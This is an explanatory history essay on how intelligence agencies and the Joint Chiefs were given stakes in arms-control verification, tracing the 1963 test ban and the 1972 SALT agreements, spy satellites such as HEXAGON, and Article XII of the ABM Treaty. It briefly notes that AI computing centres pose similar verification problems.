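# Giving Security Agencies a Stake in Verification and Cooperative Threat Reduction

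## Why an arms agreement needs the agencies that watch for threats

An arms agreement is a deal between states to limit, reduce or ban a type of weapon. Each side must then check whether the other is complying, and the people best placed to do so work for intelligence services, armed forces and weapons laboratories. These security agencies exist to detect threats or build weapons. An agreement may cut their budgets, expose their secrets and remove part of their purpose, and their opposition can defeat it.

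Governments have tried to give security agencies, or the people who work in them, reasons to support restraint. In the 1970s the United States made its intelligence agencies responsible for monitoring the first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, agreed in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). From the early 1990s it paid to dismantle Soviet weapons and funded civilian work by Soviet weapons scientists. Both efforts are of new interest because some strategists now propose that states deter a rival's bid for dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage its projects. The satellites, spies and computer intrusions that would guide such sabotage might also help monitor an agreement.

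### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence of what another state is doing. Verification means judging whether that evidence shows that the state is keeping an agreement. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a study for the US Congress, describes the process in five parts. The treaty's wording defines what the parties may do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then evaluate whether the result amounts to a violation and, if they think it does, decide how to respond. Woolf calls the evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty language can be unclear and some doubt nearly always remains after the analysis.

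Most of the data come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations), which work from outside the other state's territory. The United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty. On-site inspections, in which one state lets another's inspectors check its facilities, happen only under an agreement.

The early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests show the limits of technical advice on verification. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington also wanted inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that these numbers came from each government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not from technical experts. The usual American standard, adequate verification, also combines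 technical and political judgement. It requires detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. An intelligence agency can estimate how long detection would take, but political leaders must decide whether that is soon enough. In 1971, for example, the CIA estimated that detecting a forbidden mobile missile programme could take up to a year or so.

### What the agencies control

The agencies have influence over an agreement partly because they control the evidence of whether it is being kept. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass observed that verification depends on secret military intelligence and complex devices, so most people could not assess it themselves even if governments published everything. A president who wants to assure the public that cheating would be detected therefore needs the agencies to agree.

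In the United States, a president also needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Paula DeSutter, a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that a treaty goes to the Senate with a formal verification assessment signed by the Secretary of State, and that Congress will probably receive a separate monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies. The statute on verification assessments, as published by govinfo, requires the Secretary to assume that the other side could use any method of concealment the agreement does not expressly forbid. It also protects intelligence sources and methods from disclosure. Senators look to the armed forces too. When the Nixon administration prepared for the second round of SALT, it regarded Senator Henry Jackson, a supporter of large defence budgets, as the key figure. According to the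 OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's history staff, Nixon let Jackson choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

The agencies have another reason to resist: inspectors who visit their bases, factories and laboratories could learn their secrets, including their weaknesses. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it thought this was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

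The agencies that know most about the risks of an arms agreement also have budgets to protect. In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that their most serious reservation was the fear of "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken vigilance and the willingness to pay for defence. That is a reasonable strategic worry, but an organisation protecting its budget would be expected to make the same argument. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart.

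The agencies also don't all have the same interests. *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a National Academies committee's review of the American monitoring effort, had to cover the Departments of Energy, Defense and State, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories. A laboratory that designs warheads stands to lose work under a test ban, while those who detect tests might get more.

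### Three strategies that people run together

A government can win a reluctant agency's consent by offering programmes that the agency wants for other reasons. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that a proposed ban on all nuclear tests would not be in the national interest, because the Soviet Union could gain from small tests that nobody would detect. Negotiators then turned to a narrower treaty that left underground tests legal. According to the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* of July 1963, the Chiefs held that this version did not require on-site verification. They came to support it, provided that the government adopted four "safeguards": a vigorous programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting violations, which was the only one related to checking compliance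 with the treaty.

President Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances that included the safeguards. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, another study for Congress, Medalia (2009) judges that these assurances were instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and with him the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Medalia argues that this worked because bargaining often changes votes, while debate over a treaty's merits seldom does. The safeguards influenced the Chiefs, but so did their hope that the treaty would widen the split between the Soviet Union and China.

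The drawbacks of this bargain became clear later. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the United States might have had systems only a fraction as effective as the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. Department of Defense records show that the Chiefs were still reporting on the safeguards in 1977, when they submitted their fifteenth status report. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), they had made a similar bargain over SALT in 1972, when their approval depended on money for research, a new bomber and a new submarine.

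A government can instead give the agency a job under the agreement. The CIA's part in SALT is the standard example. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, an October 1971 address, CIA director Richard Helms said the agency expected the President to hold it responsible for monitoring whatever the negotiators agreed. It therefore wanted precise terms that covered only things it could observe. Helms insisted that the CIA was neither for nor against a treaty, though he said he would be "extremely gratified" to see real limits on the arms race rest on its work.

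His insistence on neutrality points to the danger that an agency with a stake in an agreement may overlook violations, just as one that dislikes the agreement may exaggerate them. Helms worried about officers who sat for years on committees where the policy fights took place. One such fight concerned the Soviet SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile that some officials thought could also shoot down ballistic missiles. If it could, limits on missile defences would have to cover it. Departments tended to split on this technical question according to their hopes and fears for the treaty, and Helms told his people to report the facts without regard to the consequences. A role in verification can give an agency a reason to want an agreement that works without turning it into an advocate.

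After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills to states seeking weapons. This is called redirection. It is one part of cooperative threat reduction, in which one state pays for and helps to secure or dismantle another's weapons, materials and expertise. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) records that many former champions of binding treaties decided in the 1990s that such projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties. Redirection does not in itself win over an agency at home, although the officials who run the programme may become attached to it.

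Success with one of these strategies is weak evidence that another will work, because the incentives differ. Funding for new warheads gives a laboratory a reason to tolerate a treaty but no reason to want it enforced. An intelligence service with a monitoring task wants clear rules, but it will keep its satellites even if the treaty collapses. A physicist on a research grant may need another grant in three years. None of the strategies requires the agency or the expert to adopt the diplomats' view of disarmament. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including military advantage over the other side.

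### The trade-off between transparency and security

Incentives cannot remove every objection, because some of the agencies' fears about inspection are sound. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that access that shows a state is keeping an agreement can also show an adversary where that state is weak. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may reveal how to attack the base.

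Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The arming state will keep a deal, in the simplest case, if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it would get if the deal broke down, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. The left side is the most the arming state can lose if its cheating is detected, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Better detection raises the left side, so no deal will hold below some minimum level of monitoring.

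If satellites and spies already reveal enough to assure the watching state that the other is complying, the states need no inspections. If they do not, the arming state has to allow inspections. But the more the watching state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of access no division of the benefits would keep both sides in the deal. Agreement is possible only if the watching state needs no more access than the arming state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman find that when access reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because states can add inspections until detection is good enough.

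Missile silos are easy to verify because they are large and fixed, so satellites can count them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the ease of verification depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. In 1964, Soviet missiles were hard to tell from space launchers because both used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and space rockets had their own well-known launch sites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles becoming easier to tell from space rockets. Both changes meant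 that the Soviet military did not have to admit inspectors, and even an inspector at a silo would have learned little about tanks, aircraft or factories. Counting silos did not reveal how many warheads each missile carried, which Helms told his audience nobody could yet see from a hundred miles up.

Peaceful and military work are hard to tell apart in a biological laboratory, because the organisms are microscopic and both kinds of work can use the same equipment. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. To rule out a weapon, an inspector would have to look closely at processes and records, and would see trade secrets or defensive research unrelated to any violation. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies and found that five, including modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons, presented both difficulties during at least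 part of their history. States reached only one agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of international verification. Daley adds that ordinary disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also helped to defeat the attempt to create one.

The computing centres that train AI systems are visible because they are big and use a great deal of power, but the same machines can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley warns of a loop here, in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and agencies whose approval the government needs can cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access.

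Scholars disagree about how far the agencies cause such deadlocks. An older school saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each state refuses the inspections that would reassure the other's hawks. Their model treats a state as a single actor, but in practice security agencies supply much of the estimate of what inspections would reveal. In 1951, for example, the CIA warned that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely, and in the 1980s it advised dropping inspections from the proposed treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Such estimates are sometimes wrong. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders came to believe that their military resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The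 two sides reached a treaty after those leaders discounted the military's advice and American negotiators designed less revealing inspections. Better incentives may therefore help when an agency overstates the risk, but only changing what inspectors see or what the agreement limits will reduce a real one.

### Four questions for judging a strategy

An arrangement of this kind can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so four separate questions apply to each.

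- Did the agency come to support the agreement? A favourable statement at a ratification hearing may be grudging or conditional, and an intelligence service may decline on principle to take a side.
- Did it do the new job well? For monitoring, that means finding violations that matter in time to respond, and reporting them honestly when the news is unwelcome. For redirection, it means that weapons experts did useful civilian work and stayed in it.
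- Did the danger fall? An agency may welcome an agreement precisely because it leaves the most valuable weapons alone.
- Did the arrangement last? The tests are a change of government, a cut in funds and a quarrel between the states concerned.

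## Spy satellites and the first strategic arms agreement, 1963 to 1972

The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Air Force's Vela satellites helped to check compliance, since they could detect the flash of an explosion in the air or in space. *Arms control and satellites*, a 2022 history in The Space Review based on declassified files, calls them in effect the first satellites used for treaty verification.

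Limits on missiles are harder to monitor than a ban on open-air nuclear tests. A test in the open air gives off a flash that a sensor either detects or misses. To check a ceiling on long-range missiles, the United States had to find launchers across the whole Soviet Union, count them, and keep counting as more were built. If an agreement also restricted what the missiles could do, analysts would have to estimate their range, accuracy and payload.

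### How satellites counted and measured missiles

The United States was already collecting this information for its own defence. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret body that managed American spy satellites, had two photographic systems. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed large areas to locate targets. Its pictures showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but few technical details. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took close-up photographs of a small number of targets, from which analysts could calculate the range of a missile or how much a bomber could carry. Both satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules. In the early years, CORONA's film took several days to reach the photo-interpreters in Washington.

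HEXAGON, which first flew in June 1971, replaced CORONA. Its designers wanted it to cover as much ground as CORONA with pictures as sharp as GAMBIT's. It carried four film capsules, so it could send back pictures over several weeks.

To learn how well Soviet missiles flew, which photographs did not show, the United States intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. It collected much of it from ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union, and from ships and aircraft near the places where test warheads came down. In June 1970 the NRO launched RHYOLITE, a satellite overseen by the CIA, which also collected telemetry.

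A contractor's report of November 1970 explained how the methods would work together if the Soviet Union expanded its missile defences. Photographic satellites would be the first to detect new launch sites. Satellites that picked up radio and radar signals would detect new radars, and telemetry from test ranges would help show whether the interceptors had improved.

By the late 1960s, analysts trusted the CORONA satellites enough to report what the Soviet Union had not built. In 1968 they stated flatly that it had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because they believed CORONA would have photographed any. CIA director Richard Helms said in 1972 that this confidence had allowed President Nixon to enter the SALT talks.

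### What the CIA could and could not monitor

Helms had explained the limits of that confidence in his October 1971 address to the National War College. The Soviet Union had firmly refused any on-site inspection that Washington thought useful, so a broad agreement had to wait until the United States could verify it from outside the country. Helms sorted the possible restrictions on arms by how well satellites could verify them.

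Large, distinctive objects were the easiest to monitor. The CIA could count missile silos, launch pads and aircraft, so it could monitor a limit on the number each side deployed. Verifying reductions would be harder, though probably not impossible.

What was inside an object was much harder to monitor. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the CIA could only estimate a warhead's explosive power and accuracy. A ban on all flight tests would have helped, because neither side could have improved its missiles much without testing. But the Soviet Union thought it was behind in several of these areas and refused to stop testing.

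Helms said that the CIA would notice if the Soviet Union began to deploy mobile missiles, but could estimate the number only roughly. Negotiators could therefore allow mobile missiles within an overall total and accept considerable uncertainty, or ban them altogether. A complete ban was easier to verify than a limit, because a single confirmed mobile missile would prove a violation. Helms thought the Soviet Union would gain too little from a few hidden missiles to risk the whole agreement. To gain enough, it would have to cheat on a large scale, which the CIA expected to detect within about a year.

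Helms did not promise that spies would fill the gaps, because recruiting the right agent depended too much on luck. But he pointed out that Soviet leaders could never be sure the United States had no agent who could report cheating, and he thought this uncertainty would deter them.

The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in May 1972 mostly limited things that satellites could count. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, stopped both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped their missile submarines. Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on a missile.

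The agreement left out warheads partly because they were hard to monitor, but also because the United States led in warhead technology and its leaders wanted to keep that lead. In July 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Nixon that warheads were "the last frontier of US advantage". According to the Joint Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013), Laird wanted the American proposal changed to protect this advantage.

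### The Verification Panel

The decision about what the United States could monitor went through the Verification Panel, a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Its members included Helms, Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Thomas Moorer, and senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated treaties. The panel prepared studies and options for the National Security Council.

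The panel's method gave the CIA considerable influence. The panel's staff studied each weapon separately, asking first which limits the United States could verify without Soviet help, and then combined the answers into possible agreements. Washington had decided to accept only limits that it could monitor with its own systems, so a negative finding from the CIA could remove an option before anyone debated its merits. The CIA did not make these findings alone, but Helms said that its view carried extra weight because monitoring was its special competence. His officers also helped write the definitions. For example, everyone agreed that SALT should cover strategic bombers, but not on which bombers were strategic.

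The job could have tempted the CIA to give the negotiators the answers they wanted. The dispute over the Soviet SA-5 missile is a useful test of whether it did. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who worked on the problem, later wrote that intelligence analysts had always considered the SA-5 an anti-aircraft weapon, while "defense technologists" kept proposing ways the Soviet Union might upgrade it to stop ballistic missiles. In June 1970 a Soviet official at the talks said that an upgrade would mean replacing nearly every component, which was what the CIA had been telling Washington. Stevens was defending his own side, and the Soviet official had an obvious reason to play down the missile. Still, the CIA had reached its view before the talks began, so a wish to help the negotiations does not explain it.

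Claims about monitoring could also serve an agency's other interests. Helms said that he could not promise to monitor a ban on laser defences until someone told him what one would look like. Poole reports that in July 1971 the Joint Chiefs gave Laird two reasons for opposing such a ban: the United States was very unlikely to detect secret Soviet research, and Congress was very unlikely to fund American research once a treaty had ruled out the weapon. The final treaty allowed research and testing on new kinds of missile defence but required the two sides to agree before deploying them.

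Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, worried that other agencies were overstating what the satellites could verify. In early 1971 an NRO officer complained that "other agencies have been speaking for the NRO" on the subject. The NRO asked for a formal role as a consultant to the panel's working group, mainly to moderate the optimism in the group's draft studies.

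In 1969 officials considered banning tests of missiles with several separately aimed warheads, a limit that could also have restricted spy satellites. From a distance, such a test looks like a satellite dropping its film capsules, because in both cases one vehicle releases several objects in space. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO examined whether an observer could tell them apart by differences such as weight, drag, propulsion, and the time and place of release. He concluded that none was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban. Another officer warned that if a change in the number of capsules counted as suspicious, the first HEXAGON launch would bring a Soviet challenge. The NRO had a clear interest in Allen's conclusion, although his technical reasons were sound.

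The panel had no say in Nixon's private diplomacy. From January to May 1971 Kissinger negotiated secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over linking a missile-defence treaty to a freeze on offensive missiles. Neither the American delegation in Vienna nor the Joint Chiefs knew of the talks. The CIA's control over monitoring judgements helped it shape the list of possible limits, but Nixon and Kissinger decided which of them to trade.

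### How SALT saved HEXAGON

The clearest benefit an intelligence agency got from SALT came before the talks began. An official National Reconnaissance Office history calls the development of the HEXAGON satellite the costliest and longest of the reconnaissance programme's first ten years. By late 1968 officials were debating whether to cancel HEXAGON and keep using CORONA indefinitely.

Document summaries in the National Reconnaissance Office's *HEXAGON* collection record the dispute over whether to cancel the HEXAGON satellite. In February 1969 the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed spending, named three programmes that offered large savings. Helms defended HEXAGON in a letter to the bureau's director, Robert Mayo, on 11 March, and Mayo rejected his arguments eleven days later. On 9 April Mayo met Nixon and Kissinger, and Nixon tentatively agreed to cancel the satellite.

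The CIA appealed, and Roland Inlow, an official who had helped plan for SALT, quickly wrote a series of papers arguing that the American proposals depended on HEXAGON. To assure the president that the Soviet Union was not building extra missiles, the CIA would need regular, detailed photographs of very large areas, and HEXAGON was designed to take them. CIA studies also found a fault in a rival project, the Air Force's Manned Orbiting Laboratory, that would blur its high-resolution photographs. Nixon restored HEXAGON and cancelled the laboratory. When the budget office tried again that November, the intelligence agencies replied that they needed HEXAGON more than ever because the talks were under way.

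The CIA's own 1985 account is titled "Project HEXAGON, Saved by SALT", which probably simplifies what happened. The CIA had managed the development of HEXAGON's camera, so its historians were writing about one of their agency's successes. The intelligence agencies had also wanted the satellite before SALT became an argument for it, and in July 1968 an interagency board had recommended continuing the programme. The rival's faulty pictures helped too, as did the money that Nixon saved by cancelling it. SALT seems to have tipped a close budget decision in favour of a satellite that the CIA already wanted.

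The Space Review reports that the NRO learned that treaty verification had become a powerful argument for keeping or expanding its satellites. This gave intelligence officials a reason to welcome the talks, whatever they thought of a treaty, but it is not evidence that any of them changed their minds about arms control.

### NASA's plan for an open satellite

The government needed to convince Congress and the public that it could detect cheating, but it relied on spy satellites whose existence it would not admit.

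In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of the civilian space agency NASA, proposed in a top-secret letter to senior officials that the United States build a separate satellite system with the single, public purpose of checking compliance with the treaty. Neither country would then have to reveal anything about its spy satellites. NASA also thought that if a secret satellite discovered a violation first, the government could use pictures from the public system to challenge the Soviet Union without exposing the original source.

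The government did not accept the plan, and monitoring stayed with the intelligence agencies. This avoided the cost of a second set of satellites and kept the work with the people who had the most experience. But the agencies collecting the evidence also had a strong interest in hiding how they had obtained it.

This conflict arose in practice after the treaty, when a Soviet missile-defence radar near Moscow illuminated a low-flying American signals satellite. The State Department wanted to protest this as possible interference, but the NRO objected because a protest would have revealed that the satellite had collected data from the radar. An agency may therefore prefer to let a possible violation pass rather than expose a secret source.

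### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

The two governments agreed on wording that protected the satellites without naming them. It appears in Article XII of the ABM Treaty, and the Interim Agreement contains the same provisions on verification.

The first paragraph says that each party shall use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance, in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law. Helms had predicted such wording in 1971. He said Soviet leaders knew about the American satellites and had a large programme of their own, but were very sensitive about territorial sovereignty and would not openly agree to foreign observation.

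In the second paragraph, the non-interference clause, each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means, as long as they operate in accordance with the first paragraph. This was a significant gain for the agencies. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, and French press reports soon afterwards claimed that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO found no sign of interference, but NATO governments worried that an agreement might not specifically protect satellites.

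The third paragraph forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by these means, but it exempts current practices for construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that already assembled submarines indoors could therefore continue to do so, but a new roof built to hide missile silos would be a violation.

The condition in the second paragraph left a possible loophole, because the Soviet Union could argue that a particular satellite or listening station broke international law and was therefore not protected. The United States had planned to state on the record that neither side would have to change its current monitoring practices, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. In February 1972 the Soviet delegates changed their minds and said they would reply that Article XII was sufficient.

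The American agencies then disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and Laird's office wanted at least a formal American one. The CIA, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted no statement. That March, the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972) called the issue a cause of concern and speculated that without a statement, the Soviet Union might one day challenge satellites or listening posts in other countries. The treaty also did not settle whether developing more anti-satellite weapons would count as interference.

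The question of secrecy came up again as soon as the administration had to present the agreements to Congress. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* records the argument on 7 June 1972. Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, wanted to acknowledge that satellites helped with verification but give no details. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, agreed, saying the secret had been "a king without clothes for the last ten years". General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, replied that the Chiefs had wanted any mention of satellites taken out of the text and did not want it put back. The CIA's representative also preferred to leave satellites out.

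Nixon's message to Congress mentioned satellites anyway. A covering note from the National Reconnaissance Office (1972) stressed, as Helms had told the heads of the intelligence agencies on 16 June, that this would not change the disclosure rules. The next day, according to the office's log, the White House told agencies that the government would not reveal which types of system it used for verification. The agencies had kept their secrets, but senators had to defend the treaty in public without explaining how the United States would check compliance.

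### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

The Joint Chiefs already accepted that monitoring was useful, but they had doubts about the balance of forces. The Soviet Union was building missiles and submarines quickly, the United States was not, and a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with more of both. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for intercontinental missiles against 1,054 for the United States, and up to 62 modern missile submarines against 44. These totals did not include bombers or warheads, in which the United States had the advantage.

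The Chiefs made the conditions for their support clear long before the signing. In June 1971 Moorer told Laird in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* that the United States should accompany any agreement with "an active program of hedges". On 1 May 1972 he told Nixon that the Chiefs would endorse Brezhnev's latest terms only if the government immediately accelerated Trident, a new missile submarine.

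The Chiefs gave their final consent reluctantly. On 25 May, the day before the signing, the Soviet side was still insisting on keeping some older submarines outside the limit. The Chiefs said they would "acquiesce" if the US government sped up its weapons programmes. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Moorer that the president expected full support and asked for "a warmer endorsement". The Chiefs considered "concur", "endorse", "consent" and "accept" before settling on "in accord". Poole also records that Kissinger had told Laird in March that perhaps they shouldn't reappoint Moorer if he couldn't secure the Chiefs' support.

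Pressure was only part of the explanation. Allison, who had represented the Chiefs at the talks and often argued for tougher terms, concluded that the Interim Agreement was better than an unrestrained Soviet build-up. Nixon argued in private that Congress would not pay for a crash programme to catch up, so the freeze ruled out little that the United States was likely to build.

On 2 June, a week after the signing, the Chiefs asked Laird for three "assurances":

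- a broad range of intelligence capabilities and operations to verify Soviet compliance
- aggressive programmes to improve and modernise American forces
- vigorous research and development

Only the first of the Chiefs' three headings concerned checking the agreements, just as only one of the four safeguards of 1963 had concerned detecting tests. Under the other two, the Chiefs wanted to continue work on Trident, the B-1 bomber and defences for missile silos, and to speed up development of a submarine-launched cruise missile. They also asked for a missile-defence site around Washington and enough nuclear material for new warheads. They opposed a ban on all nuclear tests because they needed tests to improve American weapons.

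Laird made the bargain public on 6 June, when he told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the new submarine and other offensive weapons. Senate hearings opened the same day on a request for military funding that the U.S. Congress' *Amended military authorization request related to strategic arms limitation agreement* identified as related to SALT.

Nixon supported the weapons but disliked Laird's tactics. In the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, a transcript of a White House tape, he worried that linking the treaty directly to the weapons would start a fight with senators who opposed more defence spending. Secretary of State William Rogers worried about a senator on the other side, Henry Jackson, who might want to delay ratification until he knew what would happen to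 the defence budget. They agreed to say that the treaty and the weapons should each be judged on their own merits.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August. The majority was so large that it is hard to know whether the assurances changed the result. But they helped the Chiefs to testify in favour, and the vote could have been much closer if the Chiefs had opposed the treaty. Jackson persuaded Congress to declare that any future treaty should provide for equal numbers of weapons.

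At least part of the money followed. A later Nixon budget requested $1.3 billion for Trident, $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The first Trident submarine became operational in 1981 and the first B-1 in 1986. But Congress refused to pay for a missile-defence site around Washington, even though Laird had guaranteed that it would. The United States finished its only other permitted site, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and deactivated it in 1975.

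SALT gave the Chiefs a stronger case for funding Trident and the B-1, which were already under way before the agreements. It limited the number of launchers, but both sides went on improving what the launchers carried, so its effect on the danger was mixed at best. The treaty did restrict missile defences, which the Chiefs had wanted to build at four sites.

### More work without more money

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) did not see the assurance about intelligence as a reward for the agencies that ran the satellites. On 29 May 1972 the Joint Chiefs had called in a paper for more and better national technical means to verify SALT. The NRO's *JCS Paper* (1972) shows that its staff had told the Chiefs' office that satellite improvements did not depend on SALT and that the intelligence budget was the real limit. The Chiefs' office left these comments out of the final paper.

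The NRO's staff also feared that congressional committees would no longer know who spoke for the satellite budget. They advised their director to remind Laird that the reconnaissance programme had its own justification. Because its budget was already secure, the NRO would gain little by tying it to a treaty that might fail, and it could lose a great deal if other departments began to speak for that budget.

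The NRO had expected SALT to add to its costs. In October 1969 it planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT launches a year, and thought that monitoring an agreement would, in the worst case, require six of each. The extra HEXAGONs would cover built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile missile defences, and the extra GAMBITs would check naval weapons every two months. Together they would cost another $144 million. The Space Review reports that the actual number of launches fell well below even the basic plan.

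| | HEXAGON launches per year | GAMBIT launches per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in 1969 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case for SALT | 6 | 6 |
| 1972 | 3 | 4 |
| 1973 | 3 | 3 |
| 1974 | 2 | 3 |
| 1975 | 2 | 2 |
| 1976 | 1 | 2 |

Coverage did not worsen as launches fell, because the satellites kept improving. The final agreements were also simpler to monitor than the worst case had assumed. If the Soviet Union began to build an entire new missile-defence site, HEXAGON would detect it. But the launch figures count against the idea that SALT rewarded the NRO for its cooperation. Hans Mark, who directed the NRO in the late 1970s, recalled that its budget was essentially flat in the first half of the decade and grew only when he used SALT to justify large new programmes.

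Treaty monitoring could also take satellite time away from other work. In April 1972 the NRO simulated several years of HEXAGON and GAMBIT missions, assuming no additional launches. It found that it could cover the treaty targets but might, in some circumstances, have to photograph other targets less often.

Within the NRO, some programmes gained more than others. By August 1972 General Lew Allen was in charge of satellite development on the West Coast. The ABM Treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from turning anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences. Allen thought such conversions would be very hard to detect, because photographs might not show the difference and Soviet crews often tested anti-aircraft missiles without telemetry. He wrote that the American position "implies a firm obligation to provide the necessary intelligence", and used this to argue for a particular satellite. Its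 name is redacted in the declassified memo, but it was probably JUMPSEAT, which intercepted radar signals. Until then, the need to detect secret missile-defence work had not seemed urgent.

Major Harold Coyle, who followed SALT for the NRO, took a different view that October. He expected the United States to collect intelligence mainly on threats, such as mobile missiles and multiple warheads, whether or not a treaty covered them. On this view, SALT gave the NRO some new priorities but did not change its purpose.

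The new responsibility was important to the CIA but did not produce a large new organisation. By October 1971 the agency had spent nearly 100 person-years on SALT since the start of 1969, but only four officers were working on it full time. It sent three more people to the talks, and their leader served as an adviser, not a delegate, to keep the CIA out of policy. Helms expected the work to grow. He said the agency would have to treat verification as a priority in itself and collect intelligence more regularly than it would otherwise need to.

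The record suggests that a monitoring role gave the intelligence agencies some practical reasons to want SALT to work, but it would be misleading to say that SALT won them over. Helms kept the CIA neutral, and there is little sign that either it or the NRO had opposed a treaty in the first place. The agreements also asked them to give up very little. No Soviet inspectors would enter American bases, the satellites stayed secret, and the non-interference clause gave them legal protection they had lacked. The Joint Chiefs had stronger objections, and it took weapons programmes and pressure from the president to win their support.

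### What the Soviet military kept

The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner and comes mostly from American records, but it shows that the Soviet armed forces also gave up little they valued. They did not have to admit inspectors or stop flight tests, and they kept the missile defences around Moscow. They could keep building modern submarines up to the agreed limit, as long as they scrapped older missiles once they passed 740 submarine launchers.

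Protecting satellites also suited the Soviet side. In 1970 the Soviet Union launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States. An American officer briefed on the talks that ended that December noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". By then the Soviet delegates had indicated informally that they would accept a ban on concealment if it left established building practices alone, and Article XII later included this exception.

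Soviet negotiators resisted when Americans asked about those practices. At the Verification Panel meeting of June 1972, Smith recalled that they had accused the Americans of trying to interfere with Soviet naval construction by pressing them to define when work on a submarine began. However, a Soviet admiral on the delegation told Allison that construction began when the hull arrived in the construction hall. The navy was evidently involved in the details, but this does not show whether it had supported the agreement or been overruled.

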